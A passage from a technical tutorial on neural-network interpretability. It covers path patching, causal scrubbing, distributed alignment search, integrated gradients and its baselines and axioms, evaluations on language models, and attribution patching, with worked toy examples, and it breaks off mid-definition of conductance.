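Components that hurt performance, like the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, cause a different error. Suppose a model's helpful components add 6 to the logit difference and its harmful ones subtract 3, leaving 3. A circuit that leaves out half of the helpful contribution and all of the harmful components also scores 3, so it appears to recover 100% of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem, which measuring KL divergence only partly addresses. Listing positive and negative effects separately before adding them up helps.

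### Path patching

Ordinary patching measures the total effect of changing a component, so it can't show whether the component affects the output directly or through other components. Suppose component A is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In one network, B copies A and the output is 3B. In another, B doubles A and the output is A + B. Noising A lowers the output by 3 in both networks. In the first, the entire effect passes through B, while in the second, 1 comes directly from A and 2 passes through B.

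Path patching separates these cases because it lets a change in one component, the sender, affect only one target, the receiver. Wang and colleagues noised the path between two attention heads as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender set to its corrupted value and all other heads held at their clean values. Record what the receiver would have computed from this altered input.
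3. Run the clean prompt once more, setting only the receiver to the recorded value. Let everything after it respond as usual.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the ordinary clean run.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute, so a route through an MLP still counts as part of the direct path. To measure a head's direct effect on the output, they made the final residual stream the receiver. In the example with A and B, noising only the path from A to the output leaves the output unchanged in the first network and lowers it by 1 in the second.

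GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, which is a good reason to leave path patching until last. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, presents the method as a formal way to state and test claims about where a behaviour is located. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that they extended it to any number of paths at once. A researcher can then noise every path outside a certain set to test the claim that the set carries a behaviour.

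In Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, three connections matter: from "Nobel" to the head that copies it, from that head to the neuron that detects the combination, and from "Peace" to the neuron. If noising every other path leaves the answer intact, these three are enough. A denoising test needs to restore only the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, because the head then passes the right signal to the neuron by itself.

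### Causal scrubbing

Path patching can show that a connection matters without showing what information it carries. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about the information as well. It replaces activations even inside the proposed circuit, using prompts that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. For the Nobel circuit, the test would run like this:

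1. State what each connection carries. Here, the head passes on only that the previous word is "Nobel", and the neuron's other input carries only that the current word is "Peace".
2. For the route through the head, take activations from a prompt that shares only the first word, such as "Nobel River".
3. For the route from "Peace" to the neuron, take activations from a prompt that shares only the second word, such as "Garden Peace".
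4. For all paths outside the circuit, take activations from unrelated prompts.
5. Run the network with these replacements, repeat with many random words, and compare the score of "Prize" with that of the unaltered model.

If the score falls sharply, the hypothesis is incomplete. For instance, the head might also pass on information about the word after "Nobel", which the replacement in step 2 would have destroyed. If the score barely changes, the information assumed to be irrelevant made little difference on the tested prompts.

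Passing a patching test is stronger evidence when the hypothesis is more specific. The hypothesis that every component needs the entire prompt allows no replacements, so it passes automatically and explains nothing. Components that hurt the model's performance can also distort the result, because scrambling one of them may make up for damage elsewhere.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues' causal tracing pointed to MLPs in the middle layers as the place where a model recalls facts, and work on editing facts relied on the assumption that such localisation tells an editor which weights to change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption by comparing what causal tracing indicated about each MLP layer with how well an edit to that layer's weights replaced the stored fact with a new one.

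The tracing results did not show which layer would be best to edit, and edits could succeed in layers other than those where tracing located the fact. Hase and colleagues then tried variants of the task, including erasing a fact and amplifying it. In one variant, the tracing results were related to how well the edit worked, but the choice of layer predicted this far better.

This doesn't show that causal tracing measured the wrong thing. Denoising changes an activation in a single run, while an edit changes weights and so alters the layer's output on every input. The edit may succeed by adding a new signal that outweighs the one the model already had. Because the residual stream is a sum, many layers can add such a signal. Anyone editing a model should therefore test edits at several layers instead of relying on a patching map.

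### Patching a learned direction

Patching a whole activation swaps everything that differs between the two runs at that site. The variable of interest, say which name occurred twice, may occupy only a few directions in a space of thousands. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of the activation to swap. The researcher first writes down a simple causal model of the task and uses it to predict the network's output if one variable took its value from another prompt. For each pair of prompts, a base and a source, DAS then replaces only the part of the base activation that lies along a direction d of length 1:

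h_patched = h_base + (d · Δ) d, where Δ = h_source − h_base

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction d by gradient descent so that the patched output matches the prediction of the hypothesized causal model, leaving the network's own weights unchanged. It can also learn several directions at once. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the patched output matches that prediction.

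Training selects d for changing the output, so d may do this in a way that the network does not use. Makelov and colleagues made this argument in 2023 with a small linear network, which *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) also analyses. The network turns an input x into three numbers, (a, b, c) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2b + c. Only c carries x to the output. The input also changes a, but the output ignores it. No input changes b, although the output depends on it, so b is a dormant pathway.

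With x = 0 as the base and x = 1 as the source, Δ = (1, 0, 1), and patching the whole state raises the output from 0 to 1. Patching along d = (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead adds (½, ½, 0) to the base state, so the output is 2 × ½ + 0 = 1. This has the same effect as patching the whole state, even though it leaves c, the only number the network uses, unchanged. The difference in a between the two inputs makes the patch activate b.

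Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern on the name task. Patching a learned direction in an MLP lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP activation raised it by 8%. They thought directions in the residual stream were less prone to this problem, and their further checks supported one they had learned there.

Wu and colleagues replied that an effect of this kind can still be meaningful, and that a well-supported case would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The disagreement is partly about what an explanation should cover. In the linear network, b is connected to the output, so the patch shows something about what the network could be made to do. But the patch is misleading as an account of how the network computes its output from x, because b is always zero in an ordinary run.

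Tanyel and Ayvaz don't try to settle this dispute. They ask how much of a learned direction's effect the network itself produces, and use the effect of patching the whole state at the same site as their reference. This involves no training, so it transfers only what the network computed there. If w is the gradient of the output with respect to the state, the effect of patching a direction is approximately

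effect(d) ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ)

and the effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. In the linear network, where the formula is exact, w = (0, 2, 1) and w · Δ = 1. The direction halfway between those of w and Δ gives the largest effect, ½(1 + √10) ≈ 2.08, and the remaining directions contribute −1.08. A training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects will favour this direction, although it doesn't isolate the variable any better.

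They tested this on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as switching to the other prompt. With the usual cross-entropy objective, which rewards a higher probability for the predicted answer, DAS significantly exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median DAS effect for each model ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the effect of switching prompts. When they changed only the objective, so that it penalised any departure from the whole-state effect, DAS typically came within 3% of that effect.

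Earlier layers showed the same problem. In six small models, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At one word of a movie review, patching the whole state moved the answer 0.09 times as far as switching prompts did, while patching the learned direction moved it 0.86 times as far. At 4,300 sites, the learned direction changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when it included a second part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04. Much of the excess depended on altered attention, since holding attention weights at their base-run values removed 58% of the total.

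Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect next to the whole-state effect at the same site. If the learned effect is larger, the difference is not extra evidence about that site, and if whole-state patching has no effect there, a learned effect is not evidence that the network uses the site. They also recommend freezing attention to see how much of the effect runs through it. At sites inside the network, the whole-state effect can be too low, because the network may produce an effect only through several positions together. Their measure allows for only one additional part of the sentence.

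The comparison measures the size of an effect, not the pathway that produces it. It would miss the misleading direction in the linear network, which acts through the wrong pathway but has the same effect as the whole state when patched. A direction that passes other tests can also have a larger effect than the whole state. On the name task, patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual vector.

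### An application to conflicting code and comments

Language models that work with code read comments and function names as well as instructions, and these can conflict. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, used patching to study what happens inside a model during such a conflict. They wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions each. In the first version, the code did what its names and comments suggested. In the second, they changed a verbal cue, for example from "even" to "odd", and in the third they changed the code instead. Neither change altered the number of tokens.

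Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had to predict each function's output. Conflicts lowered their accuracy by an average of 39.7 percentage points. Llama 3.1 had the smallest drop, from 84.4% to 64.4% with a misleading cue, and CodeLlama had the largest, from 88.9% to 42.2% with altered code. Many wrong answers were the ones the cue suggested. These rates probably overstate how often conflicts mislead models in general, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only pairs that had misled at least one of the four.

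They then patched the residual stream, one layer and position at a time, between the matching and conflicting versions, using the outputs the two versions implied as the right and wrong answers. Patching in both directions gave 720 runs, counting each function, type of conflict and model separately. The effect was largest at the changed words around layer 2 (median 1.01) and at the final position around layers 23 to 26 (median 1.00). Any sweep of the residual stream is almost guaranteed to produce values like these.

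Abdelsalam and colleagues counted any of the tokens in between as a carrier if patching it restored at least 30% of the difference between the two runs. In a function that tests whether a number is even, for example, the "0" in the comparison was a carrier. A typical run had only one carrier, though the average was 3.67. Carriers had their largest effect around layers 10 and 11, with a median of 0.52. The 30% cutoff raises the median by excluding weak effects, but the overall pattern was similar at 20% and 50%.

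The models also wrote unit tests, short checks that a function returns the expected value. Conflicts lowered the share of correct checks by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of conflict. The researchers patched positions in the prompt and in the partly written test, and measured how each patch changed the model's preference for the expected value. The effect again peaked first at the changed words, then at carriers in the prompt, then at carriers in the partly written test, and last at the position where the model fills in the value.

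These results don't explain why a model follows a comment over the code, since patching between prompts that differ only in the cue can miss the components that process the code. Abdelsalam and colleagues also patched whole residual-stream states, so they cannot say which heads or MLPs move the information, and they suggest path patching as a next step. At most, their results show that in these four models, on short functions with one planted contradiction, information about the change often passes through a few tokens in the middle layers. Replacing a single state there can move the model's preference about halfway to the other answer.

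## Computing and checking integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero for an input that strongly affects the output. In the clean state of the toy network, y = min(1, h1 + h2), both activations are 1, and lowering either by 0.01 leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, even though setting both activations to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Researchers call this saturation, and trained networks are prone to it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), in the online journal Distill, illustrates it by fading in an image from a baseline and plotting the Inception V4 classifier's score for the correct class. The score climbs early and then barely changes, so the gradient at the full image measures only the flat part. Integrated gradients also uses gradients from where the score was rising.

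### The formula and its numerical check

Let F be the output to explain, x the input and x′ the baseline. The attribution of input feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is how far the feature moves. For f(x) = x² with input 3 and baseline 0, the average gradient is 3, so the attribution is 9. This equals the increase in f, whereas gradient times input gave 18.

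Computers replace the integral with a sum:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) Σ ∂F(x′ + t_k(x − x′))/∂x_i, summed over k = 1 to m

The calculation goes as follows.

1. Choose a single number to explain, such as the logit of one class.
2. Choose a baseline and compute F there.
3. Divide the line into m equal steps and pick a point t_k in each, for example the midpoint, t_k = (k − ½)/m.
4. Compute the gradient at each point by backpropagation and average the results.
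5. Multiply each feature's average by x_i − x′_i.
6. Add up the attributions and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the two differ noticeably, increase m and repeat.

In the toy network, the two activations can serve as the input features, with (1, 1) as the input and (0, 0) as the baseline. Four midpoint steps give:

| t | h1 + h2 | Gradient for h1 | Gradient for h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
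| 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.625 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.875 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5 for each activation, and each activation changes by 1, so both attributions are 0.5. They sum to 1, which matches the rise in the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients therefore splits the credit evenly, whereas on the same network, noising either activation gave an effect of 0 and denoising it gave 1.

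Four steps are enough here only because the output levels off exactly halfway along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues took the gradient at the end of each step, t_k = k/m. With this rule, 20 steps on the toy network would give a total of only 0.9, and 100 would give 0.98 (counting the gradient as zero at the point where the output levels off). In their experiments, 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, but a translation model needed 100 to 1,000 because it was highly nonlinear.

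In a language model, each of the hundreds or thousands of numbers in a token's embedding gets its own attribution. Adding these up gives one attribution per token and keeps their total the same. Some researchers instead take the length of the vector of attributions. A token whose embedding has two attributions of 3 and −3 would score 0 by the first method and about 4.2 by the second. The second method can't distinguish a token that supports the output from one that opposes it, and its scores no longer have to add up to F(x) − F(x′).

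### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method by listing properties that any attribution method should have:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- **Dummy:** a feature that the function does not depend on gets an attribution of zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
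- **Linearity:** if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature has to account for the whole change in the output. Plain gradients fail sensitivity whenever the output is saturated. The proof of completeness requires F to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which holds for networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling.

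DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, avoids saturation by working with differences from a reference input, but it violates implementation invariance. Two networks that illustrate this are

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The networks f and g always give the same output. At the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, that output is 1. DeepLIFT's basic rule passes credit back through each ReLU in proportion to how much its output changed relative to its input. This rule attributes 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2 in f, but 2 and −1 in g. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both, because gradients depend only on the function, so its attributions to the inputs cannot reveal how the network is built inside. To study that, researchers have to apply the method to internal activations.

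Gradients can be collected along any path from the baseline to the input, not only a straight line. To support the uniqueness claim, Sundararajan and colleagues first cite a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman, on sharing the cost of a project among its users, to argue that only such path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then prove that the straight line is the only path that always treats symmetric features alike, meaning features that can be swapped without changing the function and that have equal values in both the input and the baseline. On the toy network, a path that raises h1 to 1 before changing h2 gives h1 all the credit, although the two play identical roles.

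The claim holds only for methods that use a single path, chosen without looking at the network. Averages over several paths can also satisfy all these properties. The Shapley–Shubik method, for example, switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every possible order. For min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x1 the whole output because x1 is the smaller value all along the line. Shapley–Shubik gives each feature ½ because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective". They object to Shapley–Shubik on practical grounds because it requires a lot of computation and feeds the network odd mixtures of input and baseline.

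Friedman's theorem also concerns costs, which don't fall when demand rises, whereas a network's output can go up and down. In 2022, Lundstrom and colleagues argued that this difference undermines the original uniqueness claims. They restored the claims by adding another axiom, which says that no attribution may be negative if the function never decreases on the way from baseline to input.

The axioms hold for every baseline, so none of this helps with choosing one. If the toy network's baseline is (0.5, 0) instead of (0, 0), the output starts at 0.5 and reaches 1 a third of the way along the line. The attributions become 1/6 for h1 and 1/3 for h2. They add up to 0.5, so the check passes, but h2 now gets twice as much credit as h1 for the same network and input.

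### What each baseline counts as absence

The baseline stands for the absence of whatever the input contains. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the network's score at the baseline is close to zero, so that the attributions can be read as dividing up the output. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, which a low score doesn't guarantee. For example, a picture of a microscope with a few carefully altered pixels can score zero for "elephant", but attributions measured from it would partly describe the microscope. For images, they suggest a black baseline.

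A feature that equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero, because x_i − x′_i = 0. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale therefore get no attribution, however much the classifier relies on them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is 0. With a baseline of all zeros, blood sugar would get no attribution for the model's prediction of danger, although a reading of 0 would be fatal.

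Any single colour has this problem, so the article compares several alternatives:

| Baseline | What counts as absence | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One colour, such as black | The pixel has that colour | Parts of the object in that colour get zero |
| Maximum distance | Each pixel has the valid value farthest from its own | The baseline still contains much of the image's information |
| Blurred image | Fine detail is missing | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
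| Uniform random noise | The pixel could have any value | Pixels that happen to match the noise get almost nothing |
| Noise centred on the image | The pixel's value is uncertain | The same chance matches, and the result depends on the amount of noise |
| Other training images | The pixel has the value found in some other picture | Averaging over many images takes more computation |

Averaging over many random baselines removes the chance matches. A version called expected gradients draws a new baseline and a new value of t for each sample and averages (x_i − x′_i) times the gradient. Its attributions should add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines, but reaching that total takes more samples than with ordinary integrated gradients. The user must then choose a distribution of baselines instead of a single one. Independent noise at every pixel, for instance, breaks the close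 relationship between neighbouring pixels in real photographs. The resulting maps look smoother, and the article suggests that this independence may be the reason.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word. In their translation model, they zeroed the embedding of every token except the sentence's start and end markers. But no real token has a zero embedding, so the model never receives one in ordinary use. An alternative is the embedding of a padding token, which is in the vocabulary and fills empty positions when a model processes texts of different lengths together. But models usually ignore padded positions during training, so a padding token that isn't ignored may be just as unlike the inputs the model was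 trained on.

Testing which baseline is best also requires deciding what absence means. The Distill article ranked pixels by their attributions in 1,000 correctly classified images, removed the highest-ranked ones, and measured how quickly the logit of the correct class fell. Baselines drawn from training images and from uniform noise did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when removal meant blurring the pixels. A removal test can therefore favour a baseline that shares its definition of absence. A second test blanked out a box around the centre of each map. All the baselines did about the same on it, only slightly better than random maps. The article suggests this is because the main object is usually near the middle of the picture.

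Removing pixels also creates images unlike any in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the pixels were informative. Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the pixels from the training images too and retraining the network. This solves that problem but tests a different network. If two features carry the same information and the original network used only the first, a correct attribution will point to the first. With that feature removed, the retrained network will use the second and do just as well, which makes the attribution look wrong.

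Looking at the maps cannot replace such tests. In a modified set of handwritten digits, the brightness of a patch in the top left corner was proportional to the digit, and a network trained on these images reached more than 99% accuracy. A simple edge detector gave a more convincing picture of what identifies a digit than expected gradients, which highlighted the corner. But removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it heavily. The baseline also matters here, because the patch is black for the digit 0, so integrated gradients with a black baseline would give it an attribution of exactly zero.

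### Guided integrated gradients

Maps from integrated gradients often have bright specks in parts of the image unrelated to the predicted class. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace some of this noise to the straight path. They found that the gradient along the path was about ten times as large as its component in the path's direction, so most of it reflected changes to the image that don't occur along the path. These other components would be harmless if they cancelled out, but gradients at different points tend to be similar, so irrelevant pixels accumulate attributions.

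Guided IG changes the path. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, each step moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients towards the input. Pixels with large gradients move later, when their gradients may have shrunk. The attributions still add up to F(x) − F(x′), and the symmetry proof that singled out the straight line does not rule out Guided IG, because its path depends on the network. Linearity does not carry over, since the sum of two networks generally has a different path from either one. The steps also have to run in sequence, whereas a computer can evaluate all the points on a straight line at once.

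Kapishnikov and colleagues report that Guided IG beat related methods in nearly every experiment. But choosing a path with small gradients can also produce misleading attributions. In a variation on the toy network, y = min(1, 2h1 + h2), h1 has twice the weight of h2. The straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives h1 an attribution of 2/3 and h2 an attribution of 1/3. If Guided IG moves one feature at a time, it starts with h2, which has the smaller gradient. The output is saturated by the time h2 reaches 1, so h2 gets an attribution of 1 and h1 gets 0.

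Forcing the path to return to the straight line at certain points, called anchors, reduces this effect. With one anchor at the halfway point, the attributions in this example are ½ each. More anchors bring the result closer to ordinary integrated gradients, including its noise, but they also keep the path away from regions far out of distribution.

### Comparing trained and randomised networks

If an attribution map looks the same for a trained network and a random one, it can't show much about what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so there was no real relationship to learn.

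Guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative signals at each ReLU, failed most clearly. Its maps hardly changed when the upper layers were random. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, and the sizes of the attributions stayed similar but the signs did not. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels by signed attribution, the correlation with the original ranking fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

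The formula helps explain the outline. Each attribution contains the factor x_i − x′_i, which depends on the image and the baseline but not on the network. With a black baseline, a bright bird against a dark background will therefore tend to show up even if the gradients are meaningless. Many published maps show absolute values, which discard the signs that responded to the randomisation. Researchers can check for this problem by keeping the signs and repeating the calculation on a copy of the network with random weights.

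*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* cautions against treating this check as decisive. In another modified set of digits, the brightness of scattered noise pixels encodes the right answer. Expected gradients gave similar maps for a network with more than 99% accuracy and one with random weights, even though the accurate network did use those pixels. The example is contrived, and the article recommends running such checks on unmodified data. Still, similar maps are a reason to investigate further, but they don't prove that the method has failed.

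### The impossibility theorems

Another objection concerns the conclusions people draw from attributions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues consider using an attribution to decide between two hypotheses about a model's behaviour, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. They prove that if the attribution method is complete and linear, and the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, the decision can be no better than a random guess. Integrated gradients has both properties, and neural networks easily form a rich enough class. The result also covers tasks such as finding spurious features and telling a rejected loan applicant what to change.

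Two functions of one variable show where the problem comes from. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1, and

A(x) = x

B(x) = 4x − 3x²

A and B are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness x gets an attribution of 1 in each case. But at the input, A has a slope of 1 and B has a slope of −2, so slightly increasing x would increase A and decrease B. A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that a slightly larger x would increase the output. The plain gradient gives the correct direction for both, although it doesn't satisfy completeness.

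The theorems describe the worst case. They rule out a general guarantee that a large attribution predicts what will happen when someone changes the feature. Attributions from trained networks may still usually be better than guesses, because training may rarely produce functions in which the total change and the local slope disagree so sharply. The theorems also don't contradict the claim that integrated gradients divides up the difference between two outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly on suitably altered inputs.

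Attributions can still suggest what to test. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicted whether molecules would be active against a given target, and noticed that several atoms in the same molecule had identical attributions despite being bonded to different neighbours. They inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine atom and atom-pair features, so the network treated certain atoms as interchangeable. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, the attributions suggested that the name "Charles" helped trigger a prediction of "yes or no". Replacing the name would be an easy way to check this.

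### Tests on language models

Several evaluations from 2026 compare attribution methods on language models, though not all tested integrated gradients on the models in their headline results. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Jacobian Scopes*, using six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two tasks, predicting the last word of a story passage and the last word of a translation from German. For each of 1,000 texts per task, they replaced the most highly attributed 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the drop in the log probability of the right word. The scores below combine the three drops, and a more negative score is better. Replacing random tokens in the same way scored between −0.18 and −0.42.

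| Model | Stories: integrated gradients | Stories: input × gradient | Translation: integrated gradients | Translation: input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.61 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.36 | −1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.12 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.87 | −1.36 |
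| Gemma-3 4B | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.34 | −1.17 |

Input × gradient multiplies each embedding by the gradient at the actual input. With a zero baseline, this equals integrated gradients computed with a single step at t = 1, so comparing the two methods shows what the rest of the path adds. Integrated gradients did clearly worse than input × gradient in six of the twelve cases, almost the same in five, and better in one, the translation task on Gemma-3 4B. In that case, it also beat the three methods that Liu and colleagues propose. In ten of the other eleven cases, the best of their methods was significantly better than the best existing one.

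Liu and colleagues blame the part of the path near the baseline, which they say is out of distribution and dominates the integral. In one example, a Llama-3.2 model completed a sentence with "liberal", apparently because of the word "Columbia". When the embeddings were scaled to about 1% of their normal size, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of attention heads to put much of their weight on the first few tokens regardless of content. Halfway along the path, the largest gradients were often at function words such as "and". The final attributions favoured early tokens and obscured "Columbia".

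One sentence can't show how common this is, and the table suggests that it varies between models. Integrated gradients did about as well as input × gradient on Qwen, but it should have done worse if the early part of the path always dominated. Liu and colleagues' settings may also have hurt the method's results. They used 20 steps, but Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to be the low end of what was adequate and needed 100 to 1,000 for their translation model. Liu and colleagues also scored each token by the length of its attribution vector, so large positive and negative contributions within a token could not cancel.

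Integrated gradients lost its one win when the test was repeated with padding tokens instead of zero vectors. Its large deficit to input × gradient on Gemma-3 1B also disappeared, but it fell further behind on the Llama models. The evidence against integrated gradients is therefore most consistent for Llama.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested integrated gradients with 16 steps on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They first identified a flaw in an existing test, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Methods with higher average scores keep more words and so preserve more of the output. On film reviews, random scores got a better result than integrated gradients, but they kept 80 words on average while integrated gradients kept 18. Huang and Chan corrected this by raising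 each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words.

Huang and Chan then measured sufficiency, which is how well the model's output is preserved when the model sees mostly the highly scored words, and comprehensiveness, which is how much the output changes when those words are removed. Integrated gradients beat random scores on sufficiency in all ten combinations of model and dataset, but on comprehensiveness in only five. No method was consistently best on sufficiency, and most had an advantage over random scores only when more than half of the words were kept. Huang and Chan can't say whether the models need that much context to do the task or the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

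Whether an explanation appears better than chance can depend on how words are removed. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and compared the result with keeping random sets of the same size. They either deleted all the other tokens or replaced them with tokens from other texts. When they used attention weights to explain Llama-3.2's answers about whether one sentence follows from another, the top tokens beat the random sets 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random.

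However, these results come from attention weights and plain gradients. Basu and Chakraborty left integrated gradients out of the tests on large language models because of its memory requirements and ran it only on BERT, across five datasets. They describe its results there as strong, but it significantly beat random tokens on 0% of examples in all five. The method may have done better than that figure suggests. With 100 random sets per example, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. If they applied their correction for multiple testing across all the examples in a dataset, about a tenth of the examples would have to reach that minimum before any counted as significant. A rate of 0% would then rule out widespread success but not success on a few examples in every hundred.

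One response to the out-of-distribution problem is to train the model to represent missing information. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs that is trained to fill in tokens hidden behind a special mask token. The model thereby learns a representation of "no information at this position", so they argue that a baseline made of masks is in distribution by construction. For integrated gradients, this would solve the problem only at the start of the path. The points in between are blends of a mask embedding and a word embedding, which the masking procedure does not produce.

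## Estimating component effects with gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which is manageable for the heads of GPT-2 small but not for every neuron in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in Chinchilla 70B on a single 1,024-token prompt, because each neuron has its own activation at each position. Gradients from a single backward pass can estimate the effects of all these patches.

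### The link between patching and integrated gradients

Let M(a) be the output measure as a function of one component's activation a, with everything else that feeds into the calculation fixed. Patching replaces a with a + δ, so its exact effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). Suppose the replacement happens gradually, through a + tδ as t goes from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, M changes at the rate ∇M(a + tδ) · δ, and adding up these changes gives the whole effect:

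M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) · δ dt

The right-hand side is integrated gradients, with a as the baseline and a + δ as the input. It is useful for dividing the patching effect among the numbers in the activation. Each number gets its own attribution, and the attributions add up to the exact effect. Integrated gradients is an inefficient way to get the total alone, since every step of the integral needs a forward and a backward pass, whereas one patched forward pass gives the total directly.

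Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, keeps only the gradient at the starting point:

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ

This estimate treats M as linear between the two activations. A forward pass on each prompt gives δ for every component, and one backward pass gives the gradients. Researchers take the gradient in the clean run to estimate the effect of noising, and in the corrupted run to estimate the effect of denoising.

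For one pair of prompts and N components, the costs compare as follows:

| Method | Passes | For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2 forward, then 1 forward per component | 146 forward |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients along each component's own line, S steps | S forward and S backward per component | 1,440 forward and 1,440 backward for S = 10 |
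| Integrated gradients along one shared line, m steps | About m forward and m backward in total | About 5 forward and 5 backward for m = 5 |

The toy network, y = min(1, h1 + h2), shows how inaccurate an estimate can be when it uses the gradient at only one end. Suppose we treat h1 and h2 as one activation and corrupt both together, so a = (1, 1) and δ = (−1, −1). The output falls from 1 to 0, an effect of size 1. The gradient is (0, 0) at the clean end, which gives an estimate of 0, and (1, 1) at the corrupted end, which gives an estimate of size 2. The average gradient along the line is (½, ½), as before, which gives the correct size, 1.

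If only h1 changes, attribution patching gives the exact effects for both noising and denoising. Integrated gradients along the shared line matches neither, because the integral recovers a component's patching effect only if no other component changes along the path.

### Conductance

Conductance carries the attributions of input features into a hidden layer. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define it for a hidden unit y, an input x and a baseline x′ as

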